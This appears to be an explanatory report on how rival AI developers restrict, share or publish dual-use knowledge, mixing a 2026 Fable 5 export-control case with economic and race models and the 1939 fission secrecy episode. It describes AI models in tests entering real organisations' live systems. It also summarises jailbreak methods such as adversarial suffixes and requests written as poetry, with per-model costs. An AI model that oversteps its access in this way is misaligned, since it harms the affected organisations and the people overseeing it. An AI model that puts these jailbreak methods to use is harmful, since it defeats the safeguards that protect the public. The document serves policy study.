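# How Competing AI Developers Restrict, Share and Leak Dual-Use Knowledge

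## What is dual-use knowledge in AI, and with whom can it be shared?

Dual-use knowledge can help people protect against a harm or cause it. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) gain a lot of this knowledge by training and testing models, including how to get past a model's safeguards, what dangerous things it can do, which defences work and why accidents happened. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached, also compete with one another for customers, staff and money. Each developer therefore has to decide whether to keep each finding secret, share it with a rival or a government, or publish it.

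Suppose a developer's testers find a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, and the same prompt also works on two competitors' models. Fixing its own model is easier for the developer than deciding whom to tell. If it tells no one, anyone else who finds the prompt can use it against the competitors' models. If it tells the competitors, it gives away security work and has to trust them not to leak the prompt. If it tells a government, the government may act against one of the companies. Publishing the prompt would give it to attackers and defenders on the same day.

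A jailbreak that works on one company's model can also work on another's. In 2023, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, the engineering company Bosch and the non-profit Center for AI Safety found a string of text that made many chatbots answer a forbidden question when added to it. According to SC Magazine's *Researchers find 'universal' jailbreak prompts for multiple AI chat models*, it worked up to 84% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude. Researchers in Italy later got past the safeguards of 31 systems by writing their requests as poetry. According to The Indian Express' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, such results occur because the leading companies all build their guardrails with the same basic techniques.

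The finders in those cases were outside researchers, but in June 2026 researchers at a developer, Amazon, got past the safeguards of Fable 5, a model Anthropic had released on June 9. They prompted it to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one instance it wrote code showing how to exploit one. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that Amazon called US officials on the evening of June 11, and that at least five other companies called too. By the next night the government had put export controls on the model and Anthropic had switched it off for everyone. Axios did not report whether Amazon had warned Anthropic first.

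Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the controls ended on June 30, argued that the finding was minor. Every other model the company tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that the output was unremarkable, but it does not show that Amazon's prompt would have beaten the other models' safeguards, which is what matters when deciding which rivals to warn.

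### Dual use and information hazard

Anthropic wrote in a later post on Fable 5's safeguards that every security capability "can under certain circumstances be helpful to both attackers and defenders". Used that broadly, the term "dual use" doesn't distinguish one capability from another, so developers have to judge how much each capability helps each side. Anthropic sorts requests to the model this way. It blocks help with ransomware, because attackers gain far more from it than defenders do. Writing exploits is harder to classify, because professional testers do it every day with their clients' permission, and they differ from criminals in who they are and who authorised their work. Fixing known bugs, at the other end of the scale, carries little chance of abuse.

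The danger of a piece of knowledge also changes with time, because it depends partly on what everyone else already has. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in real-world software. In December 2021, when no other tool could have found the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak scores zero on the company's draft severity scale.

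"Information hazard" is a wider term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper catalogues harms and expressly leaves aside how they compare with the benefits of information, so calling a finding an information hazard is not a sufficient reason to hide it.

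Bostrom distinguished several ways in which information can be hazardous. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or, in AI, the exact wording of a jailbreak. An idea hazard is a general idea that can enable harm without such details. Once people hear that prompts written as verse can get past a model's safeguards, many of them can write their own. An attention hazard can arise even from published material, because an attacker faces a vast number of possible methods and benefits when somebody points to the promising ones. Bostrom added that clumsy secrecy can also draw attention to an idea, since an adversary who notices the concealment infers that the idea is valuable.

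The definition does not specify whose harm counts. Bostrom's catalogue includes both the enemy hazard, where information strengthens someone who threatens us, and the competitiveness hazard, where it only strengthens a business rival. Under his usage, a company that withholds a document because of "information hazards" might be protecting the public from a weapon or its own sales from a competitor.

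### Seven kinds of knowledge

The sensitive knowledge that developers hold falls into seven kinds, which differ in who gains and who gets hurt when the knowledge travels.

Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, including jailbreaks and ways of poisoning training data. Any developer with the same weakness benefits from learning about it, provided it can produce a fix. In the meantime, an attacker could use the model to harm people, most of whom are customers of neither company. Anthropic's severity scale reflects this risk in discoverability, one of its four axes. A technique that is already public gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero. Disclosure therefore makes a jailbreak more severe on that axis. The post describing the scale also cites the long-held view among security researchers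 that responsible disclosure of software flaws helps defenders more than attackers. The two positions are consistent only where defenders can act on what they learn.

Threat indicators are technical signs of an attack or attacker, such as a pattern of account sign-ups or a network address. *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) lists reports on malicious users that OpenAI has published since February 2024, which describe tactics such as phishing and influence campaigns. Other developers gain most from the raw indicators, because a group that loses its accounts at one company can open new ones at the next. If the indicators reach the group, it learns how it was detected. Sharing them can also harm innocent users who match a pattern.

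Capability findings concern what a model can do. Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to a small number of organisations after finding how quickly it uncovered software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI then restricted similar technology. Early word of such a finding gives governments and software makers time to prepare, but it also gives attackers a reason to seek access, and rival developers learn from it that the result is attainable. The effect on rivals is a clear example of Bostrom's idea hazard, in which merely demonstrating that something is possible can help others repeat it.

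Safety methods are defences against misuse. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches a conversation and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says it stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Sharing such methods could bring large benefits because defences are so uneven. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests safeguards, ran the same publicly documented attacks against four leading models (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful requests, cost about $58 to find on xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none on Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after more than $14,000. An attacker refused by one model can try another, so the public gains when the weaker developers catch up. However, the stronger developers lose a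 selling point, and an attacker who learns exactly how a classifier works can design around it. Some safety methods also make a model follow instructions better, which a rival can use commercially.

Training methods are sensitive mainly for commercial reasons. If a rival obtains a developer's recipe for teaching a model to carry out long programming tasks, for example, the rival saves time and money at the developer's expense. Bostrom calls this an intellectual property hazard. People outside the industry are also at risk when the recipe produces a dangerous ability, because one more company can then reproduce that ability, perhaps with poorer safeguards.

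Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. OpenAI tightened protection of its Astra model's weights because the model can carry out cyberattacks, according to News Anyway's *AI Model Containment Failures Expose Cracks in Frontier Safety Testing* (2026). Other developers publish their weights, which lets researchers and small firms study and host the models themselves. But nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. Users may also be at risk, since open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones in a tracker by the safety company Gray Swan, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

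The last kind of dual-use knowledge is facts about incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 tests and found three cases in which its models had entered the live systems of real organisations. News Anyway reports that two of the organisations had not known about the intrusions. They benefited from being told, as would any developer running tests with a similar set-up. Publicising the incidents too early could have let a second intruder in through the same hole. A developer that discloses an incident mainly endangers itself, through lawsuits and lost trust.

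### The range of audiences

The smallest audience is a team inside the firm, usually the people who will make the fix. Even that team can be awkward to choose, because the June export order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, and many of Anthropic's staff are foreign-born.

When a flaw affects only or mainly one rival, it makes sense to tell just that rival. Developers can contact each other directly, but outside researchers may have given up that option by signing a non-disclosure agreement. Rich Barton-Cooper, who has reported jailbreaks to several companies, and Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that the agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's reward programmes for biological and chemical jailbreaks leave it unclear whether a finder may warn a second affected company. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber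 jailbreaks expressly allows it.

A closed group of rivals can deal with a flaw that many models share. Such flaws are common enough that *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for a shared flaw-reporting system, treats coordination among several developers as a central difficulty. The existing group is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry non-profit through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange threat information under a March 2025 agreement. The maker of Grok, the model that FAR.AI broke most cheaply, is not among the six, so it would not receive a warning confined to the group. The FMF intends to try sharing with other frontier developers, according to its progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*.

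Sharing knowledge with a government differs from sharing it with a group of companies in more than the size of the audience. A government may not pass on what it learns to the developer who could fix the flaw. In the Fable case, officials heard from Amazon on Thursday. On Friday, according to an Anthropic source who spoke to Axios, they gave the company 90 minutes to take its models down and did not explain the threat. A government also has powers that no rival has, so it is both the most useful audience in an emergency and the one a developer has most reason to fear.

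The public is the widest audience. The 2023 researchers gave their data to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before they published. Private warnings do not always get results. When researchers at Ben Gurion University told the major providers about another cross-model jailbreak, some never replied and others answered that their reward programmes did not cover jailbreaks, as Singh (2025) reported in *AI chatbots can leak hacking, drug-making tips when hacked, reveals study*. Publishing can then put pressure on providers, but it cannot be undone, whereas a developer who starts with a smaller audience can always widen it later.

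### Motives for withholding

Developers withhold knowledge because it is dangerous, because it is worth money, or because it could get them sued or embarrassed. The FMF keeps some of its safety tools from the public, citing information hazards. Developers ordinarily keep training methods secret for commercial advantage. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a written record of a model's risks might later help plaintiffs prove negligence. A company worried about this has a reason not to acknowledge reports of risks. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The lack of a further response could be due to fear of liability or a shortage of staff to handle reports.

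Outsiders cannot tell from a developer's silence whether it is withholding knowledge for safety or for commercial advantage. The two motives often coincide. A model that finds software flaws better than any competitor is dangerous and valuable because of that ability, and its developer may not know which consideration weighed more. The withheld information is usually the evidence outsiders would need to settle the question. In the Fable case, officials reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used Amazon's method. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* notes that the basis for the suspicion remained unclear, and Anthropic disputed it, so outsiders could not judge how urgent the danger was.

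Developers' conduct over time offers some clues to their motives for secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic's programme for biological and chemical jailbreaks forbids participants to discuss even resolved ones without consent. They suggest that the ban would lapse after the fix if danger were the only reason for it. This is a fair inference but not conclusive, because a jailbreak that one company has fixed may still work on another's model. They also argue that Anthropic's cyber programme is more open because of outside pressure, not because the risk is less severe, though instructions for a biological weapon are arguably worse to leak than most hacking techniques. Independent grading of jailbreaks would help more than guessing at intentions. At present developers grade jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and have an interest in marking them low. Anthropic's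 draft scale is one attempt at a common standard, and the FMF has since proposed its own rating system, which Ferreira (2026) describes in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

Motives for speaking can be just as mixed. AI Central's *Investor and Informant* stresses that Amazon is Anthropic's investor, cloud host and competitor. Amazon might have called Washington to serve the public or to hurt a rival product, though the latter would also have hurt its own investment. Politico, cited by Financial Express, reported that the government had asked for Amazon's opinion first. Amazon declined to discuss the matter.

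### Sharing, reporting and response

People often call any transfer of safety information "sharing", which hides differences in who must disclose it and when. A brief that the Frontier Model Forum published in May 2026, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, separates three activities.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
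|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone identifies an incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | Usually from industry to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Who takes part | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

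Sharing is usually voluntary, while reporting is usually required by law. When Anthropic halted its cyber tests in July and notified the three organisations, it was responding. Notifying a regulator would have been reporting, and describing the faulty test set-up to other developers so that they could check their own would have been sharing.

The FMF argues that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange triggers a duty to report, or if they fear penalties, liability or a competitive loss. The argument is plausible, but the FMF is an association of the companies that would have to file the reports, and they have an interest in keeping the definition of a reportable incident narrow. Amazon's phone call doesn't fit well in any of the three columns, because it went to a government after a particular discovery, as a report would, but concerned another company's model.

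## When does sharing with a rival help, and when does it raise the risk?

Companies sometimes share useful knowledge with direct competitors even though no law requires it. *Cooperation Between Rivals* (von Hippel 1988, first published as an article in 1987) describes this practice among American minimills, steel plants that melt scrap in an electric furnace. Von Hippel interviewed managers at the four largest companies in the industry and six others chosen at random. All ten companies reported routinely trading proprietary process know-how, sometimes with direct rivals. Some had trained competitors' workers free of charge or sent staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment. He added an eleventh company, Quanex, because other managers had named it as an exception, and it did not trade. Von Hippel could not check the managers' claims about trading, but their detailed accounts closely resembled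 one another.

A trade typically began when an engineer with a problem called someone he knew at another company. The person who took the call kept the answer to himself if it was vital to his company's position. He helped if it was useful but not crucial and the caller seemed likely to have something to offer later. Nobody kept a tally of favors, but managers at two companies told von Hippel that exchange "must be reciprocal". Most of what they traded was know-how that a competent engineer could have worked out alone, given time and money.

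Secrecy was profitable when a company had something its rivals could not easily reproduce. One steel minimill was the only one that could roll a particular shape, and it earned an extra $140 a ton from it for several years. For comparison, making a ton of ordinary wire rod cost about $284 in 1981. The minimill lost this advantage when its production staff infuriated its sales department by explaining the technique to a competitor at a trade meeting.

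Von Hippel explained the pattern as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side gains most by taking without giving, although both do better if they cooperate than if they both refuse. Suppose each of two companies knows one thing that the other doesn't. Let R be what a company earns from a piece of know-how when both have it, and ΔR the extra it earns while the other lacks it. If both share, each earns 2R. If both refuse, each earns R + ΔR. A company that takes without giving earns 2R + ΔR and leaves its partner with R. Over many rounds, a habit of sharing therefore pays when R is larger than ΔR. With R at $10 million and ΔR at $4 million, mutual sharing brings each company $20 million and mutual refusal $14 million. If ΔR rises to $15 million, refusal brings each company $25 million, and the companies stop trading.

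The same know-how can cross that line over time. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they exchanged most know-how freely, stopped when a big government contract was coming up, and resumed once somebody had won it. Withholding know-how mattered more near the deadline because a rival no longer had time to work out the answer for itself. An AI developer about to release a model is in a similar position, so it might share least in the weeks when a warning about a new model would be most useful.

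### Why rivals keep talking, and why they stop

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, companies have a reason to cooperate only if each can tell when the other has stopped. This is often hard to tell when they share knowledge, because a rival that sends nothing may have found nothing. Economists have also described how companies may keep sharing because each needs the other's last idea to come up with its next one.

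Suppose two competitors take turns developing ideas. If one honestly discloses an idea, the other has a chance p of building a further idea on it. Each new idea saves b times as much money as the one before, where b is slightly less than 1. The companies compete for a share θ of their customers, and each has the rest of its customers to itself. A company that keeps an idea worth $1 secret earns the full dollar. If it discloses the idea, it earns only 1 − θ, because competition passes the saving on to the customers both companies serve. However, the other company may respond with a further idea, worth pb as much on average, which may lead to another worth (pb)², and so on. The whole chain is worth (1 − θ)/(1 − pb) on average, which is more than $1 when pb is greater than θ. For example, if p is 0.5 and b is 0.95, the rivals keep sharing ideas as long as they compete for less than 47.5% of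 their customers.

A company has less reason to pass the results on to a third competitor, because it would be giving away everything it has learned in the hope of one more idea. With the same p and b and a 10% overlap in customers, it would pass on a stock of six ideas but not seven. Weak ideas therefore spread much more widely than the best ones, which stay within small groups.

This account fits joint research on defences, where one developer's improvement to a classifier can suggest the next. It fits reports of flaws less well, since no developer needs a rival's jailbreak to find its own. In the model, honest exchange breaks down when ideas do not depend on one another, because a company can mislead its rival and keep receiving the rival's ideas, and the rival finds out too late to retaliate.

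Another drawback of sharing security information is that it often describes the sender's own weaknesses. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models two competitors that decide how much to invest in security and how much to tell each other about breaches, then set their prices. In the model, the more a company tells its rival, the more likely a leak becomes, and the company loses customers if one occurs. Its rival saves money on security and looks more trustworthy to buyers. Leaks were a concern at the time. In January 2003, Next Generation Software Services accused CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting security flaws, of passing the company's findings to third parties, including potential competitors, and later severed ties.

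Each company in the model still shares something, partly because sharing makes customers trust its rival more. The rival then has less need to cut its prices, so the sharer can charge more too. When one company shares or invests more, the other does the same. Both share less than would maximise their joint profit, because each ignores what its rival gains. Even the amount that would maximise joint profit is less than what is best for society, because joint profit doesn't include the gain to customers.

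The result depends on customers noticing and rewarding the cooperation. Without that reward, neither company shares anything. Gal-Or and Ghose also warned that the sharing centres of the time had no well-designed way to stop free-riding, in which a member collects others' reports and withholds its own.

The two models give opposite results on how competition affects sharing. Rivals who trade cost-saving ideas stop doing so when competition becomes closer, but Gal-Or and Ghose found that companies share more when their products are closer substitutes. The results differ because of what the knowledge does for the rival. An idea that lowers a rival's costs lets it undercut the sharer, and when Gal-Or and Ghose added such savings to their model, the incentive to share weakened. A warning that prevents a frightening accident protects demand for everyone's product. An AI developer would therefore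 risk more by sharing a cheaper way to run a classifier than by sharing news of a dangerous flaw.

Rivals who bargain explicitly over information face a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. A buyer cannot tell what information is worth until the seller discloses it, and by then the buyer has it for nothing. A developer that offers to swap one jailbreak for another has to reveal its own first or ask the rival to trust its description. The minimill engineers avoided this problem by asking for nothing immediately in return. An engineer who received advice tried it, saw whether it worked, and owed a favour.

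### A worked decision

Some assumed numbers show how these considerations combine. A developer has found a flaw that also affects one rival. It gains from warning the rival if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > A + q × C

Here p₀ is the chance that the rival has an accident if nobody warns it, and p₁ is the chance if somebody does. L is the developer's own loss from such an accident, for example through lost public trust or hasty regulation. A is the commercial advantage the developer gives up by warning the rival, q is the chance that the warning leaks, and C is the developer's loss if it does.

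Suppose the warning cuts the chance of an accident at the rival from 10% to 2%, and an accident would cost the developer $100 million. The warning is then worth $8 million to the developer. If sharing it gives up an advantage worth $3 million and carries a 5% chance of a leak costing $40 million, the expected cost is $5 million, so the developer shares. But if the rival's accident would also send the developer customers worth $60 million, its net loss from the accident falls to $40 million. The warning is then worth only $3.2 million, less than the cost of sharing, so the developer withholds it.

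The risk also grows with the number of companies the developer tells. If ten companies each have an independent 5% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 40%, and the expected cost of a leak rises from $2 million with one company to $16 million. If only one of the ten has the flaw, telling the other nine adds risk without any benefit.

The public's interest can differ from the developer's in either direction. Suppose an accident would do $1 billion of harm to outsiders and a leak would do $500 million. Warning the one rival prevents $80 million of expected harm and adds $25 million, so the public benefits from the warning even in the case where the developer keeps quiet. Telling all ten companies adds about $200 million and prevents only $80 million, so the public is better off if the developer doesn't. But a developer that nobody could blame for a leak would set C at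 zero and might tell all ten.

### How knowing a rival's strength can make a race more dangerous

Competitors can learn about each other's capabilities as well as their flaws, and this can change how carefully everyone works. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

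In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. They looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own, under three conditions: teams know no team's capability, not even their own; they know only their own; or they know every team's.

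If two teams have e = 1 and µ = 2, and neither knows its own or its rival's capability, both choose complete safety. Cutting safety by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by half a percentage point, but it would add a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to cut safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

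If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that capability. A strong team expects to win and can be careful, while a weak one takes risks. A disaster is therefore likely only when both teams are weak, and the overall risk is one in three.

When each developer knows the other's capability, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.5 and its rival 1.3. The rival has nothing to lose by dropping every precaution, which gives it a score of 1.3. To stay level, the leader must cut its safety to 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If capabilities were private, the same leader would choose a safety level of 0.75, for a risk of 25%. A leader ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe, but only a quarter of races have a lead that large. The average risk across all races is about 42%.

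The formulas in the paper give these risks for other cases:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but companies that test their own models can hardly remain ignorant. In practice, they choose between private and public information, where the difference in safety is smaller and either can be safer. Public information is safer in the third row, where enmity is moderate and cutting corners helps a team more than skill does. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested that teams share more when enmity and the importance of capability are both low, and keep their knowledge secret when either is higher. They added that secrecy can make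 it harder to build trust, and that trust would lower enmity.

### What changes when luck matters

The danger of a narrow lead depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) replaced it with a rule under which a lead only improves the odds of winning. Two states race for a military technology, with capability, safety and enmity defined much as before. The probability of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−m × lead)), where e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and m measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1, 77% when m is 6 and 98% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

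In this model, states compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut their precautions when they discover they are close. When small leads decide the race and enmity is high, the second effect is stronger and public information is more dangerous than private information. When luck plays a larger part, even close rivals gain little by cutting precautions, and public information becomes safer. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, public information becomes the safer of the two when the parameter m is about 6. A race in which states don't know even their own capabilities is still at least as safe as one in which each state knows only its own.

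The disagreement is therefore about decisiveness, or how far a small lead in AI settles the outcome. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology builds incrementally on an existing one, and low when researchers must search widely for an idea that works. AI development involves some of both, and they concede that decisiveness is hard to measure.

Their historical cases give mixed support. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States learned that it was behind but close, prioritized its own satellite project, and reached orbit within four months. This matches the prediction for close rivals. They also argue that ignorance of Soviet weakness drove the American build-up of long-range missiles. By their own figures, though, the United States had 40 missiles in 1961, when it learned that the Soviets had only 4, and more than 1,000 by 1965.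 Most of the build-up came after the United States had learned of Soviet weakness, so something other than ignorance must have sustained it.

In both models so far, safety depends only on the winner. Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster. Each state then bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit, so it takes fewer. With no information and full enmity, giving the loser as much influence on the outcome as the winner halves the safety level. This version is closer to AI development, where a company in third place can also have an accident.

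### Safety knowledge spent on speed

Even safety methods may not always be good to share. A developer divides limited resources between making a technology better and making it safer, which Trager and other colleagues had earlier called the safety-performance tradeoff. A shared method that makes safety easier frees some of those resources, and the developer can spend them on more safety or on more speed.

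Armstrong and colleagues did not include shared safety methods in their model, but adding them is simple. With no information, full enmity and a µ of 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and give up 0.5 of their score to reach it, so the risk of disaster is 50%. If both teams then receive a method that supplies 0.25 of safety without lowering their scores, each gives up only 0.25 of its score and puts the 0.25 it saves into speed. Each team's total safety is still 0.5 and the risk is still 50%, because giving up a little safety improves a team's chance of winning by as much as it did before.

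Suppose instead that the method cuts the score a team must give up for each unit of safety by a third. The teams still give up 0.5 of their score, but they now reach a safety level of 0.75, and the risk falls to 25%. A ready-made filter that a developer can add to any model may work like the free 0.25, replacing precautions it would have taken anyway. A more efficient way to test for dangerous behaviour is closer to the second case, since it makes each further check more worthwhile. Real methods probably fall somewhere between the two. A developer deciding what to share would benefit from asking what the recipient is likely to stop doing once it has the method.

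Sharing can also be part of a bargain about restraint. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the lagging state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side keeps to the pact out of self-interest. The choice of what to share matters because a laggard that catches up may become more dangerous. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

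### When attackers can read it too

Publication gives the same knowledge to rivals, attackers and everyone else. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) proposed judging publication by whether it helps people who would misuse a finding more than people who would protect against misuse. Its factors include whether adequate defences are possible and whether people outside the scientific community would discover the same thing anyway.

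Disclosing an ordinary software flaw tends to favour defence, because the maker can write a patch, users can install it, and criminals may well find the flaw on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe found that people in AI had borrowed this conclusion from computer security, and they warned against assuming it holds for AI research.

Publishing a jailbreak prompt adds little risk if attackers already trade it and the developer can block it within a day, and it helps other developers check their models. A technique such as writing forbidden requests as poetry is a harder case, because it exploits a general weakness in guardrails that nobody can patch as quickly as a single bug. Whether publishing it helps or raises the risk depends mostly on whether attackers would have thought of it themselves, which the finder can rarely know.

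In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He judged the short-term effects of more openness to be mostly good, but he was concerned about the period when advanced AI arrives. Openness about code and science, and possibly about capabilities, would narrow the gap between competitors, and a developer with a narrow lead may have to forgo any safety method that causes delay. He thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly beneficial even then.

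Bostrom's worry about narrow leads rests on the same mechanism as the race model he wrote with Armstrong and Shulman, and it weakens in the same way if luck plays a large part. His more favourable view of sharing safety measures holds best for methods that make further safety easier to achieve.

### What the models leave out

None of these models includes all the parties an AI developer has to think about. The race models contain no attackers, and disasters come only from the competitors' carelessness. The models of trade between companies include no government that can order a product off the market after hearing about a flaw, which the US government did with Fable 5.

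The models also treat each kind of knowledge separately, but a single report can contain several kinds. If a developer warns a rival about a prompt that makes models write working exploits, it reports a vulnerability but also reveals what its own model can do. The warning might prevent an accident, but the rival might also learn from it how close the race is.

The race models also assume that public information is true, but real competitors exaggerate. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of factories turning out missiles "like sausages" and later admitted he had been bluffing. A developer could likewise overstate its capabilities to attract investors, or its safety to reassure regulators, and a rival that believed the claim would respond to a lead that did not exist.

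Finally, the models treat a company as one decision-maker, although the people who pass on knowledge have their own interests. Von Hippel suggested that an engineer might help colleagues at competing companies partly to improve his chances of being hired there. The engineer would still have reason to guard his employer's vital secrets, since employers are wary of hiring someone who has betrayed a previous one.

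## What happened when scientists tried to restrict dangerous findings?

Physicists studying uranium in 1939, cryptographers in the 1970s and influenza researchers in 2011 all made discoveries that someone wanted to keep unpublished. One secret lasted well over a decade, while other attempts at secrecy failed within weeks or months. In all three fields, secrecy also meant that, at least for a time, people who could have used the knowledge for protection didn't have it.

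### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began planning for nuclear secrecy before anyone knew how to release nuclear energy. He realised that if one neutron, a particle from an atom's nucleus, could make an atom emit two more, each might do the same to another atom, and the chain reaction could power a bomb. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. The historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) reports that leading British physicists received him coolly. They thought his reaction could not work, which was true of the versions he was then considering, and suspected he wanted the patent for the money.

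In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them, a process called fission. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a weapon he thought would probably never work, and Szilard by assuming it would work and taking precautions.

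Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on how many neutrons each fission released. By mid-March the Columbia group had estimated about two (the true value is about 2.5), which made one look barely possible. German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia on March 15. A few days later, after a long argument, Fermi accepted the majority's wish and asked *Physical Review* to delay the group's papers.

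Szilard and his friends then set out a plan in a telegram to Paris. Authors would send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would go privately to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a team in Washington agreed to withhold future results. Niels Bohr also agreed, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris was the main one that had not yet agreed.

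Joliot's group had already published that fission releases neutrons, but not how many. Szilard argued that the others should keep withholding their results, because Joliot would be at a disadvantage if they could read his work and he could not read theirs. Similar pressure kept von Hippel's steel engineers trading know-how, but such pressure works only on someone who expects the others to keep their word. Joliot found it hard to believe that every laboratory would honour an unprecedented pact, promoted as far as he knew by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If someone else published first, his group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He also disliked secrecy on principle and thought the private manuscripts would reach Germany anyway.

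Poor communication made things worse. Szilard's first letter to Joliot, in February, had said only that a cable might follow, but none came for weeks. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days after Szilard and did not mention secrecy. An American news release then claimed, wrongly, that the Washington team had detected the same neutrons before the French, so the finding no longer seemed secret. Szilard cabled that the Washington result was harmless and that the team had promised to cooperate, but Joliot replied that he would publish.

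Joliot's group published its estimate of three to four neutrons per fission in *Nature* on April 22, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries. Joliot, however, thought a bomb was many years away, and he was right about the only design physicists then had in mind, which used tons of natural uranium.

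After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard asked an official committee on uranium to act, and in April 1940 an admiral observing its meeting suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors and persuaded others to hold back theirs. He also proposed paying young physicists who gave up publications before they had made a name for themselves. In June, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step in making plutonium, the element later used in the Nagasaki bomb. They had not realized that their work on new elements was connected to fission.

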